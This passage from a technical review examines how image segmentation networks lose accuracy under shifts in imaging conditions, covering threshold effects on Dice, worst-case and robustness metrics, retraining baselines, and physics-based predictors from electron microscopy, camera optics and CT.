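The cross-entropy here is the average over foreground pixels, with a sigmoid turning each margin into a probability. The last column gives the result of Basit and colleagues' detection rule when the foreground is counted as one lesion.

The mean margin falls in a straight line, and cross-entropy rises a little faster with each step. Dice falls by only 0.09 over the first two steps but by 0.64 over the next two. Detection changes from yes to no at a shift of about 3.4. The maximum slope of the fall in recall is 0.40 divided by the standard deviation of the margins, so an image whose foreground pixels have similar margins loses them at nearly the same shift.

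The choice of score also affects whether a tester could have predicted the drop. Fitting a quadratic curve to the first three Dice scores, up to s = 2, and extending it to s = 4 predicts a score of 0.57, more than twice the true value of 0.27. The same method predicts a cross-entropy of 1.21, compared with the true value of 1.41, and predicts the mean margin exactly. Recording a continuous score alongside Dice is therefore worthwhile, even if only the mask matters in practice.

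Researchers have debated the same effect in language models, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models grow. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a threshold can jump while the underlying quantity changes only in small steps. It also shows that the jump is steeper when a score requires several parts to be right at once. A segmentation score that counts a scan as correct only if the network finds every lesion would behave this way. If a scan has five lesions and the network detects each one independently, a fall in the chance of finding each from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the chance of finding all five from 0.59 to 0.17.

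Some jumps remain when a continuous score replaces a thresholded one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) replaced accuracy with continuous scores for a language model during training and found the same abrupt change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) identifies a transition from several independent continuous measures changing together. The training loss stayed smooth in that case, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that the change was gradual.

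If a segmentation network's Dice score drops abruptly but its cross-entropy does not, the likely cause is the threshold that converts probabilities into a mask. This is still a sudden failure for the user, though some authors would call it an artefact of the metric. A lesion can vanish from the mask all at once even when its probability declines smoothly. Cross-entropy is useful for predicting such a drop.

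### Averages over images and networks

The illustration extends to a set of images that differ in difficulty. Let each image have its own mean margin at s = 0, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, while the pixels within an image still have a standard deviation of 1. The two variances add up to 10, so the average recall is

Φ((3 − s)/√10).

At its midpoint, this curve is 1/√10 (about 0.32) times as steep as the curve of a single image. The average recall there is 0.5, but only a third of the images have a recall between 0.1 and 0.9. Another third have lost more than nine-tenths of their foreground, and the remaining third less than a tenth.

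The average curve would be exactly the same if all images were equally difficult and the pixels within each had a standard deviation of √10, but then every image's score would decline gradually. Measuring the mean more precisely cannot distinguish the two cases, so a tester has to report the mean, the distribution of scores across images, and the share of images that fail at every setting.

The usual mIoU for street scenes can't show whether a loss is spread across many images or concentrated in a few, because it adds up the pixels of the whole dataset before dividing. Suppose the union of a class's predicted and correct areas is 9,000 pixels in one image and 1,000 in another, and the IoU is 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second. The pooled IoU is 0.81, while the mean of the two images is 0.45. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*,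 propose calculating IoU per image and also averaging only the lowest q% of the scores for each class.

Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on each of 12 datasets. On PASCAL Context, a collection of everyday photographs, the mean of the per-image scores, averaged over classes, ranged from 46% to 60% across the networks. The mean over the worst 1% of images was 0% for every network. Most networks scored worst on the same images, and Wang and colleagues name difficult lighting and small objects among the causes. These were ordinary test images with no deliberate shift, so a tester needs both means at the training settings before attributing failures to a shift.

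A high mean can also hide failures under a shift. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, trained two small networks on simulated MRI slices of brain tumours and tested them under eight corruptions. They counted a slice as failed if its Dice score was below 0.65. Under moderate motion blur, one network had a mean Dice of 0.948 on 120 slices with tumours. At least one of those slices must have failed, because the study reports how well a warning signal separated failed slices from the others, which cannot be measured without a failure. Under a brightness change, the mean was 0.981 and no slice failed. The mean of 0.948 does not show how many patients would have received an unusable mask.

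Calculating the share of failed images requires a cutoff score. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, accept a Dice cutoff where the application supplies a natural one, but warn that it otherwise discards information and causes discontinuities. If every image falls from 0.66 to 0.64, a cutoff at 0.65 raises the share of failed images from zero to 100%, even though the scores have barely changed. Plotting the images' scores in ascending order, as *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) does for kidney CT, requires no cutoff. A separate plot for each setting would show whether scores decline across the whole set or a growing number of images drop to very low scores.

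Averaging over trained networks can mislead in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 language models of each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into an accurate group and an inaccurate group on additions longer than those in training. The share of successful models grew with size, so the most common accuracy jumped while the mean changed much more smoothly. Two groups remained when the team measured a continuous error instead of accuracy.

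That experiment varied the size of the model, and nobody has shown the same pattern for segmentation networks under acquisition shifts. The result is still a reason to plot each trained network separately, because if half of them fail at one defocus and half at another, the mean curve won't match any of them.

### Units on the horizontal axis

Suppose a network's Dice score falls by 0.05 each time the radiation dose halves, from 0.90 at full dose to 0.70 at one sixteenth. On a logarithmic dose axis, the scores form a straight line. On a linear axis, the curve is eight times as steep over the last halving as over the first, so the loss looks like a collapse near zero dose. On a noise axis, where noise grows as 1/√dose, the curve flattens as noise increases and is about a third as steep over the last halving as over the first.

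Stretching an axis can make a steep slope gentle but can't remove a true jump, although the two look alike when the number of tests is finite. An operator who wants a working range needs an axis in the units of the instrument's control, while a researcher looking for the cause may prefer noise level or blur width. The tester should choose the axis before seeing the results and publish the actual settings so that others can redraw the curve.

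Severity levels from 1 to 5 are not a physical axis at all. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal report the following Dice scores under increasing Gaussian noise:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.323 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Attention U-Net | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.193 | 0.089 |

An Attention U-Net is a U-Net with added filters that suppress irrelevant parts of the copied features. The standard deviation of the noise runs from 0.15 to 1.40. If the levels are evenly spaced, the Attention U-Net's largest drop lies between 0.46 and 0.78. If each level is a fixed multiple of the one before, the drop lies between 0.26 and 0.46 and is about 1.6 times as steep as with even spacing. The loss is sudden under both assumptions, since the third score cannot be predicted from the first two.

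The way the study scores slices without a tumour may also contribute to the drop. The scores in the table are averages over 400 slices, and about 53% of the slices in the whole collection contain no tumour. Under the usual convention for empty masks, such a slice scores 1 if the network marks no tumour and 0 if it wrongly marks even a few pixels. The study's results under occlusion, where patches of the image are missing, fit this convention. The mean score was 0.793 on tumour slices and 0.900 on all slices, which matches the average expected if every slice without a tumour scored 1 (0.47 × 0.793 + 0.53 × 1 ≈ 0.90).

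At noise level 3, the Attention U-Net scored 0.911 on tumour slices but 0.486 on all slices. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the gap to method, because the higher score comes from averaging 30 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But if the tumour slices had kept their 0.911 and every other slice had fallen to 0, the overall mean would be 0.43, so much of the sudden loss at this level could come from stray pixels in healthy slices. At level 5 the overall mean is 0.089, well below that 0.43, so the tumour outlines must have failed by then. Separate curves for slices with and without tumours would show how much each group contributes to the loss.

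The same study describes blur as eroding performance gradually, but its strongest motion blur is 13 pixels wide. If a network's accuracy collapsed at 20 pixels, its decline could still look gradual over the tested range. The shapes of two curves can be compared fairly only if both extend far enough to reach a similar loss. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), which tests medical models that answer questions about images, increases noise or blur over 13 steps in stated units and ends with a completely black image. For a segmentation network, the score on a black image would mark the bottom of the curve, because the image contains no information from the specimen.

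### A procedure for finding a sudden drop

These problems suggest the following test:

1. Choose the axis, a score for the mask and a continuous score before looking at any results.
2. Test a coarse grid of settings on the same images, then add settings inside the interval with the largest drop. Stop when the drop spreads over several intervals, or when the spacing is finer than the instrument can reproduce.
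3. Repeat the test with several networks that differ only in their random seed, and plot each one.
4. Fit a smooth curve and a curve with a breakpoint to all settings except one, and predict the missing score. Do this for each setting in turn.
5. Report the steepest drop between neighbouring settings with its uncertainty, and the share of failed images on either side of it.

Three networks are often too few for the third step. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) tested networks trained on computer-generated images on real near-infrared images from inside cars. Three runs of one network type had mIoUs between 29.7% and 33.1%. A range like this shows ordinary variation but gives little information about rare failures. If one in five trained networks fails abruptly, three runs will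 include no such failure about half the time, and ten runs about one time in nine.

For the fourth step, a suitable smooth curve is

P(s) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp((s − m)/w)),

which falls from an upper score U to a lower score L around the setting m. The width w measures how sudden the fall is, since the curve completes the middle 80% of its drop over a distance of 4.4w. The breakpoint curve consists of two straight lines that need not meet at a setting τ. It has five adjustable values and the smooth curve has four, so the comparison needs at least eight or so settings, several of them near the drop.

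Testing on held-out settings is necessary because the more flexible curve can fit known points better without predicting new ones. For example, the quadratic surface for MRI timings has a high R² on the 49 settings used to fit it, which is weaker evidence than predicting held-out settings well. If the breakpoint curve predicts better, the drop is narrower than the spacing between tested settings can resolve, though the score may not actually jump. The smooth curve can also predict better when failure is sudden, because w may be small. The width should therefore be compared with how much the setting varies in normal use. A drop spread over 2 nanometres of defocus is sudden for a microscope whose focus drifts by 5 nanometres, but harmless for one that holds its focus to within 0.1 nanometres.

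Neither curve fits a score that falls and then recovers. *What Breaks Scribble-Supervised Segmentation?* (2026) tested five networks trained on corrupted labels. Their mean mIoU dropped sharply, rose again at an intermediate level of corruption and then fell to 1.46%, compared with 70.08% for clean labels. The study corrupted labels rather than changing how images were acquired, but a microscope's oscillating contrast could plausibly produce a similar curve. Plotting the points before fitting a curve would reveal this pattern.

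The steepest of several measured drops tends to overestimate the true drop. If the true score is constant over seven settings, each measured on different patients with a standard error of 0.03, the largest of the six apparent drops will typically be about 0.05. Using the same patients at every setting reduces this error. A tester can also find the steepest interval with half the patients and measure the drop with the other half. Repeating the calculation on resampled patients and trained networks gives an estimate of the uncertainty. Slices or patches from one patient have to stay together because they are not independent.

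### What the summary scores leave out

Most benchmarks reduce the curve to a single number. The simplest is the mean performance under corruption, which is the average score over all corruptions and severities. It does not show which corruption caused a loss or how well the network performed on clean images.

Other scores compare the loss with a reference. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested street-scene networks under 19 corruptions. They define degradation as D = 1 − mIoU and divide its sum over severities by the same sum for a reference network:

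CD = Σ D / Σ D_ref.

This is the corruption degradation, and lower is better. Its relative form first subtracts the degradation on clean images:

rCD = Σ (D − D_clean) / Σ (D_ref − D_ref,clean).

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a network's mean mIoU under corruption by its own clean mIoU. This ratio is the paper's robustness score, and higher is better.

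These scores can give different rankings of two networks' robustness. The following table shows the scores calculated from Kamann and Rother's results for two networks under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. ICNet is the reference.

| Measure | ICNet | PSPNet | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | 65.9% | 78.8% | PSPNet |
| mIoU under noise | 8.4% | 15.4% | PSPNet |
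| CD | 1 | 0.92 | PSPNet |
| rCD | 1 | 1.10 | ICNet |
| Noisy mIoU / clean mIoU | 0.13 | 0.20 | PSPNet |

PSPNet produces better masks than ICNet under noise, although it has lost more percentage points (63.4 against 57.5). Neither CD nor rCD shows that both networks are practically useless at this noise level. The results also leave out the two strongest noise levels, because Kamann and Rother average only the first three of five severities for this type of corruption.

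The relative form can also exaggerate trivial losses. In the same study, the networks Xception-71 and GSCNN lost 2.2 and 0.6 points under a realistic lens blur. With GSCNN as the reference, Xception-71 has an rCD of 3.7, although it still scores 76.4%.

A network can be inaccurate and still have a high robustness score. One whose accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.27 scores 0.90, while one whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.56 scores 0.70, even though it is twice as accurate on the corrupted images. This matters for Hamscher and colleagues' paper because one of their training methods, which changes the style of whole images, improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Their contrast, noise and phase tests also each include a level that leaves the image unchanged, which raises the score.

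Unequal spacing between severity levels affects any plain average of the scores. Stillger and colleagues therefore calculate the area under the severity curve, joining neighbouring points with straight lines, and divide it by the range of severities. Their noise levels are 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a network scores 0.70 at the first four levels and 0.10 at the last three. The plain average is 0.44, because most levels are at the weak end, but the normalised area is 0.27. However, the area depends on where the range ends, and extending the noise to 1.5 would lower it further without any change in the network.

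The area under the curve also doesn't capture the curve's shape. A steady decline from 0.9 to 0.1 and a sudden drop between the same values halfway along both average 0.5, so a benchmark that publishes only such averages cannot show whether failure is gradual.

The worst score over all corruptions, which Agnihotri and colleagues calculated beside the mean, addresses a different weakness of averages. They call it the generalization ability measure, GAM, and take it at a single severity:

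GAM₃ = min over c of mIoU(c, severity 3).

The same idea distinguishes two networks with similar averages in Kamann and Rother's table. Over the 19 corruptions, a network with a ResNet-101 backbone has a mean mIoU of 42.9% and GSCNN has 41.7%, but their lowest scores are 11.9% and 2.6%, respectively.

GAM does not reflect the scores on the other corruptions, and its value depends on which corruptions are tested. GSCNN's lowest score, for example, comes from impulse noise, which may never occur on a particular camera. Because GAM uses one severity, it also cannot show whether the network failed just below that severity or at a much lower one. Agnihotri and colleagues found that GAM correlates so highly with the mean over corruptions that they consider the two interchangeable. That may hold for ranking the networks they tested, but a user who has to know which setting will make one network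 fail needs the full list of scores.

### Retraining a reference network

Even a complete degradation curve does not show why accuracy fell. The new images may no longer contain the information needed, or they may contain it in a form that the network never learned to use. Training a second network at the new setting helps to separate the two causes. Let A be the original network's score at its own setting, B its score at the new setting, and C the score of a network trained and tested at the new setting. The total loss splits into two parts:

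A − B = (C − B) + (A − C).

Retraining recovers C − B of the lost accuracy, and A − C remains. If A is 0.85, B is 0.40 and C is 0.75, retraining recovers 0.35 of the 0.45 lost. The remaining 0.10 estimates the loss caused by information missing from the measurement. This estimate is probably too high, because a better network or more training images might recover some of the loss. For a fair comparison, both networks need the same architecture and number of training images, and their test images need to show the same objects.

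Stillger and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to measure how well their training methods work. On real near-infrared street scenes, a network trained on such scenes scored a median mIoU of 67.0%, and one trained on computer-generated colour images scored 21.6%. Their best method, which needed no labels on real images, raised the second score to 50.4%, closing 63.6% of the gap. The gap can't be attributed to the camera alone, because the images also differ in what they show, with the generated streets coming from a video game and the real ones from Seoul.

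The reference has to match the condition under test. When Stillger and colleagues added noise to the street scenes, they still divided each network's score by the score of the network trained on real images, with 100 meaning equal performance. Two networks trained on altered synthetic images scored 102 and 113. The network trained on real images was not an upper limit for noisy images because its training set did not contain this noise.

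*Instant Video Models* (2025) shows how much accuracy a network can recover when its training does include the corruption. On driving videos with impulse noise, a standard segmentation network had an mIoU of 0.051, and adding small modules trained for that noise raised it to 0.399. Under JPEG compression, the score rose from 0.109 to 0.337. But these modules combine information from successive frames, so the recovered accuracy does not prove that a single corrupted frame still contained enough information to reach it. For example, when patches were missing from the images, the modules raised the score from 0.060 to 0.405, presumably by using what earlier frames had shown in the same places.

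Simulations can supply measurements and labels for retraining at every setting with little effort, but collecting them for real images takes much more work. A tester using real images can instead retrain at only one setting on each side of the steepest drop in the original network's score. If the retrained networks score nearly the same at both settings, the measurements still contain the information needed for segmentation, and the sudden loss comes from what the original network learned.

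## Predicting the loss from the physics of the instrument

Retraining a network at a new setting shows how much usable information the images still contain, but only after someone has collected and labelled those images. For an electron microscope, an equation describing the lenses can estimate this before any images are collected. In December 2025, Rangel DaCosta and Scott used simulated micrographs of nanoparticles and more than 12,000 networks to test whether this estimate predicts how well a network works outside its training conditions.

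### What the microscope passes on

A thin specimen absorbs almost no electrons. It mainly delays the electron wave, by a different amount at each point, and a camera records intensity but not delay. Defocus and other lens errors turn part of the delay into differences in brightness. To describe how well they do so, microscopists treat the specimen's pattern as a sum of regular stripes. The spatial frequency q is the number of stripes per unit length, and the contrast transfer function T gives the strength and sign with which the stripes appear in the image:

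T(q) = 2 · A(q) · E(q) · sin χ(q).

A is the aperture, which blocks electrons scattered beyond a certain angle and so removes the finest detail. E is the damping envelope. The electrons differ slightly in energy, so the lens brings them to focus at slightly different distances, and this focal spread δ blurs fine detail:

E(q) = exp(−(πλδ)² q⁴ / 2),

where λ is the electron wavelength. Rangel DaCosta and Scott simulated a 300-kilovolt microscope with a focal spread of 1 nanometre. At those values, E is almost 1 for stripes 0.35 nanometres apart and falls to one half for stripes about 0.07 nanometres apart.

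The phase shift χ describes the lens errors. Defocus Δf contributes πλ·Δf·q². Spherical aberration contributes a term in q⁴, because rays through the outer part of the lens focus at a different distance from central ones. If the two terms have opposite signs, they can keep χ nearly constant over a band of frequencies, so the microscope passes the whole band with the same sign.

Most of the simulations use cadmium selenide. For its atomic planes that are 0.35 nanometres apart, the value of sin χ from defocus alone is 0 at zero defocus, 0.25 at 5 nanometres, 0.48 at 10 and 0.95 at 25. A perfectly focused lens without errors would therefore show almost nothing of a specimen that only delays the wave, so an image "in focus" can be the hardest to segment.

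### Measuring amount and overlap

Rangel DaCosta and Scott reduce the comparison of two imaging conditions to two numbers. The first is the share of possible information that reaches the image,

ε = ∫|T|² dq / ∫|E|² dq,

where the damping envelope sets what is possible. (The factor 2 in T would let ε reach 4. Since the paper treats ε as a fraction, the calculations here leave the factor out.) The second is the overlap between a training condition T and a test condition T′,

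σ = ∫|T||T′| dq / ∫|T|² dq.

An example with four equally wide frequency bands and E = 1 shows how they behave. In the third row, the test condition passes fine detail instead of coarse detail.

| Condition | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | ε | σ from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, T | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Weaker test, T′ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
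| Shifted test, T″ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

For the weaker test, the products of the bands add up to 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.52 and the squares of the training bands add up to 1.04, so σ = 0.52/1.04 = 0.5. Swapping the training and test bands gives σ = 0.52/0.26 = 2. The measure is deliberately asymmetric because a network trained on strong detail may miss the same detail when it becomes faint, while one trained on faint detail has an easier task when the detail becomes strong.

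The shifted test has the same ε as the training condition, so Δε (the change in ε, test minus training) is zero and the difference shows up only in σ. But a low σ can mean either that the microscope passes the same frequencies more weakly or that it passes different ones. Multiplying the σ values for the two directions separates these cases. The product is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the weaker test, which has the same pattern across the bands as the training condition, and about 0.05 for the shifted test.

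Both measures use the size of T but not its sign, so a complete reversal of contrast does not change them. They also weight all frequencies equally, even those at which the specimen has no detail.

### Changing only the defocus

In their first experiment, Rangel DaCosta and Scott simulated images of cadmium selenide particles on amorphous carbon at 11 mean defocus values, from −25 to +25 nanometres in steps of 5. Individual images varied around each mean with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre. They combined four learning rates with four batch sizes for 16 training settings, and trained 20 networks for each setting and defocus, or 3,520 in all. Each network trained on 512 images, before rotations and flips, for 128 passes. After every pass, the team calculated each network's loss on validation images from all 11 conditions.

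The networks trained at 0 nanometres learned slowly and ended with a high loss on their own kind of image. Almost all of them did better at the other defocus values than at home. In the other direction, images at 0 nanometres were usually the hardest test for networks trained elsewhere. The measure ε accounts for both results. If defocus is the only lens error and the aperture blocks nothing, the integral works out to

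ε = ½ · [1 − exp(−(Δf/δ)²)].

This is about 0.21 for the set at 0 nanometres and 0.50 for all the others, averaged over the 1-nanometre variation between images. Moving away from focus more than doubles the information in the images.

Networks performed best at defocus values close to the one they were trained at, and almost as well at values of similar size but opposite sign. The small effect of the sign is surprising, because reversing it turns bright atoms dark. Rotating and flipping the training images does not reverse their contrast, so it cannot have taught the networks to handle this change. They may have relied more on the texture of the particles than on whether the atoms were bright or dark. Since ε and σ do not depend on the sign of T, they predict no loss of accuracy when only the sign is reversed, and the observed loss was small.

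Networks trained at +5 and +10 nanometres of defocus did worse after 128 passes than after 32, and those trained at slightly positive defocus generalised worst overall. Rangel DaCosta and Scott suggest that the cause might be the order of the specimen's layers, since the simulated beam always reached the particles before the carbon. T does not include this order, so training at +10 and at −10 nanometres gives the same ε and σ, although the resulting networks generalise differently.

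### The same measures in nanometres

Microscope operators set the defocus directly, so the following table converts ε and σ to defocus. It applies to a network trained at exactly 10 nanometres of defocus and makes the same assumptions as the formula above.

| Test defocus (nm) | ε | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
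| 15 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Both measures fall sharply within 2 nanometres of focus. Loss can therefore change smoothly with ε and σ but steeply with the microscope's focus setting. The defocus experiment could not have shown such a steep change, because it tested focus settings 5 nanometres apart and only one lay in this region.

Away from focus, σ is almost the same at 5, 15 and 25 nanometres. It sets the 0-nanometre images apart but fails to explain why the networks did better at nearby defocus values than at distant ones, probably because it weights all frequencies equally. With these settings, about 83% of ∫|E|² comes from detail finer than 0.2 nanometres, while much of what distinguishes a particle from carbon is coarser.

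The real change near focus is probably less steep than in the table. The formula treats the specimen as a flat sheet, so neither measure accounts for its thickness. The simulated particles were up to 5 nanometres thick, and the image simulation included this thickness, so their upper and lower atoms could not all be in focus together.

### Changing five lens errors at once

The second experiment tested the measures more broadly. Rangel DaCosta and Scott varied defocus by up to 15 nanometres and spherical aberration by up to 0.1 millimetres, along with two kinds of astigmatism and coma, which distort the image differently in different directions. They drew a random combination for each training set and trained 4,096 networks, of which 3,089 reached a loss of 0.05 on images like those they were trained on. They then tested these networks under up to 32 new combinations each, for a total of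 72,864 evaluations.

When σ was near 1 and ε changed little, the loss stayed close to its value under training conditions. It rose as σ fell, and also when the test images contained much less information than the training images. When the test images contained much more, some networks did better than they had on images like those they were trained on. The loss changed smoothly across the whole plot of σ against Δε, and the paper concludes mainly from this that the networks fail smoothly and predictably.

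The results support "predictably" only in a limited sense: a microscopist who knows the lens errors could use σ and Δε to judge which of two new conditions is riskier. But the paper shows the relationship only as a coloured scatter plot, without a fitted formula or a prediction error, so the microscopist can't work out how large a loss to expect at a σ of 0.7. The existing evaluations would be enough to estimate this by fitting a surface to some of the networks and predicting the loss of the others.

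The plot is also weak evidence against sudden failure. It compresses five lens errors and their directions into two numbers, so neighbouring points can come from very different microscope settings. Each point is an average over many images whose lens errors varied slightly around the target, which smooths out any narrow drop.

About a quarter of the networks are missing from this analysis because they never reached a loss of 0.05. Networks learned faster and better from training sets with a high ε, so those trained on images with little information were probably the most likely to be excluded. The smooth pattern therefore applies mainly to networks that had learned their own task well.

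### Particle structure and general-purpose predictors

The measures no longer predicted the loss when the specimen changed. Rangel DaCosta and Scott trained another 4,608 networks on particles of materials with different crystal structures, including copper, silver, silicon and iron oxide, placed on either carbon or silicon nitride. To account for the specimen, they replaced T with ω·T, where the weight ω is large at frequencies where the particle's atoms scatter strongly. The loss showed no smooth or consistent pattern when plotted against these weighted measures.

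To find the reason, they ran one set of simulations in which all structures had the same chemistry, using only zinc or zinc sulfide, so that only the arrangement of atoms differed. In another calculation, they stopped averaging ω over directions, since averaging hides a crystal's symmetry. Neither change helped. They also trained these networks differently from the earlier ones, with another optimisation method and for at most five passes, so the comparison with the aberration experiment isn't exact. Still, the results don't justify using ε and σ when both the microscope setting and the material change.

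The team also tested two predictors that need no knowledge of the microscope. The first was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one data distribution differs from another. They trained a small network to tell two sets of images apart and estimated the divergence from the features it had learned. The divergence was large both when the test images had little overlap with the training images and contained less information, and when they had a high overlap and contained more. Accuracy falls in the first case and can rise in the second, so a large divergence shows that the images have changed but not whether the network will get worse.

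The second was the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the network's parameters change slightly. The team calculated it on images from all 11 defocus conditions for 48 networks trained at −15, 0 and +15 nanometres. When a network generalised well, the curvature was similar on the new images and the training images, and the steepest directions tended to align as training continued. Rangel DaCosta and Scott consider this promising, but the method as they tested it needs correct masks to calculate the loss on the new images, and anyone who has those masks can measure the drop in accuracy directly. The method could help explain why a network generalises, but it would have to work without labels to serve as a warning. Other predictors use only the images and the network's outputs.

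### Dose, detector and network design

All these experiments used simulated images, one network design (a U-Net with about 14 million parameters) and a dose of 300 electrons per square ångström. The team judged smoothness by cross-entropy, not by the finished masks. It did not apply ε and σ to the real micrographs from the group's 2023 study, which also included different doses.

T does not include dose, so two images taken at the same focus have a σ of 1 and a Δε of 0 even if one has a tenth of the dose of the other. The measures therefore predict no loss. Larsen, Lomholdt and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Noise Limitations of Neural Network Segmentations in High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy* that the loss can be large. They trained networks on simulated gold particles and tested them on a series of real images of one particle, in which the dose rose from 10 to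 over 1,000 electrons per square ångström. A U-Net trained on doses of 100 and above found the particle only at doses within that range.

The MSD-net, a different design, keeps the image at full resolution and spaces its filters out to cover larger areas. With the same training images and test series, it found half of the particle at a dose about 70% lower than the U-Net needed. A measure calculated from the imaging conditions alone would have given the same prediction for both networks, so it has to be calibrated separately for each design.

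Larsen and colleagues compared the area of each mask with the area found at the highest dose, because the particle drifted and no correct masks existed. They tested only one particle and relied on this indirect reference, so the exact doses may not apply elsewhere, but the difference between the two designs is large.

Rangel DaCosta and Scott propose accounting for the detector by multiplying T by the detector's modulation transfer function, which describes how strongly it passes each spatial frequency. The noise model of Larsen and colleagues suggests this is not enough. In the type of detector they used, a layer that converts electrons to light blurs the specimen's signal and the random variation in electron counts equally, so their ratio at each frequency stays the same. Only the readout noise, which the electronics add afterwards, makes the blurred detail harder to recover. At high doses,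 the correction would therefore overstate how much detail the network loses. A measure that covers both dose and detector has to compare signal with noise at each frequency.

### Cameras and light microscopes

The modulation transfer function (MTF) is a similar measure for ordinary lenses. *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (2018) describes it as the loss of contrast in a striped pattern at each stripe width. An ordinary camera passes coarse detail best, and a lens without errors passes more than any real one. In an electron microscope, however, a lens without errors or defocus passes almost nothing.

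Optical engineers therefore compare a real lens with an ideal one. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, introduced a close counterpart of ε, which they call the optical informative gain:

OIG = ∫|MTF|² dk / ∫|MTF_ideal|² dk,

where k is the spatial frequency. The older Strehl ratio divides the areas under the two curves without squaring them.

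A windshield acts as an additional, slightly irregular lens in front of a car's camera. To examine its effect, the study tested a street-scene network on 40 images blurred by simulated defocus and astigmatism. The network had been trained on images from a roof-mounted camera with no windshield in front of it. The Strehl ratio and the OIG determined the network's mIoU to within the uncertainty of the measurements, whereas the windshield's refractive power and the MTF at a single frequency did not. A second network, which performed several driving tasks, showed similar trends.

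In a larger test, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, trained a network on 5,400 street images with simulated blur and measured its mIoU under 1,331 combinations of lens errors. They compared the mIoU with each optical measure using Chatterjee's rank correlation, which approaches 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the measure determines the mIoU, whatever the shape of the curve. The correlation was 0.75 for both the Strehl ratio and the OIG, and 0.54 for the MTF at half the highest frequency the sensor can record. Suppliers of driver assistance systems had recently begun to set requirements using the MTF at this one frequency.

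An invented example shows why the MTF at one frequency is not enough. Suppose an ideal lens has MTF values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in four bands from coarse to fine, and the requirement applies to the third. One windshield reduces the values to 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and another to 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0. Both have an MTF of 0.1 in the third band, but the OIG is 0.55 for the first windshield and 0.13 for the second. With small lens errors, the MTF falls steadily towards finer detail and one value gives a fair idea of the rest, but with large errors it falls and rises again, so one value no longer indicates the others.

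Wolf and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores, an exponential decline for strong blur plus a straight line for weak blur. Its coefficients can help define a working range for an optical measure that a manufacturer can check on a windshield before installing it. The images were simulated, so this range would still need to be confirmed with real windshields.

The highest mIoU, about 67%, occurred at the average level of blur in the training images, not on the sharpest images. By contrast, the electron microscopy networks trained at 0 nanometres did better on images with more information than their training images. More information can therefore help a network, but it doesn't always outweigh a mismatch with training. The Strehl ratio and the OIG measure only the amount of information, so it would be useful to add an optical version of σ, with the MTF in place of T.

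Evidence from light microscopes is less direct. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guidelines for Cell Segmentation Models Under Optical Aberrations in Microscopy*, blurred images of cell nuclei with simulated astigmatism, coma, spherical aberration and trefoil (a three-sided distortion). At equal strength, the type of lens error made little difference to how accurately two versions of a segmentation network outlined the nuclei. The four types had similar MTF curves when the errors were weak, but the curves separated as the errors grew stronger. In this case, the strength of the error may therefore predict the loss about as well as the full MTF does. A correlation like the one calculated for windshields would test this.

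The loss depends on network design for ordinary lenses too. *Computational Imaging for Machine Perception* (2022) tested several street-scene networks on images with simulated lens errors. All of them tolerated slight errors, but at the most severe level they lost between 17 and 48 percentage points of mIoU. Transformer-based networks were much more robust than convolutional ones, although a convolutional network had the best score on clear images. An OIG threshold derived from one network could therefore be far too loose for another.

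### CT and MRI

In CT, software does much of what a lens would do. A reconstruction kernel is a filter that the scanner applies when it turns its measurements into an image. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* describes how hard kernels give sharper but noisier images than soft kernels.

Physicists can measure both effects. To make lung screening comparable across hospitals, *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening* scanned a test object on different scanners and measured each kernel's MTF and noise power spectrum, which gives the strength of the noise at each spatial frequency. It then looked for the kernels on other scanners that came closest to one reference kernel on both measures.

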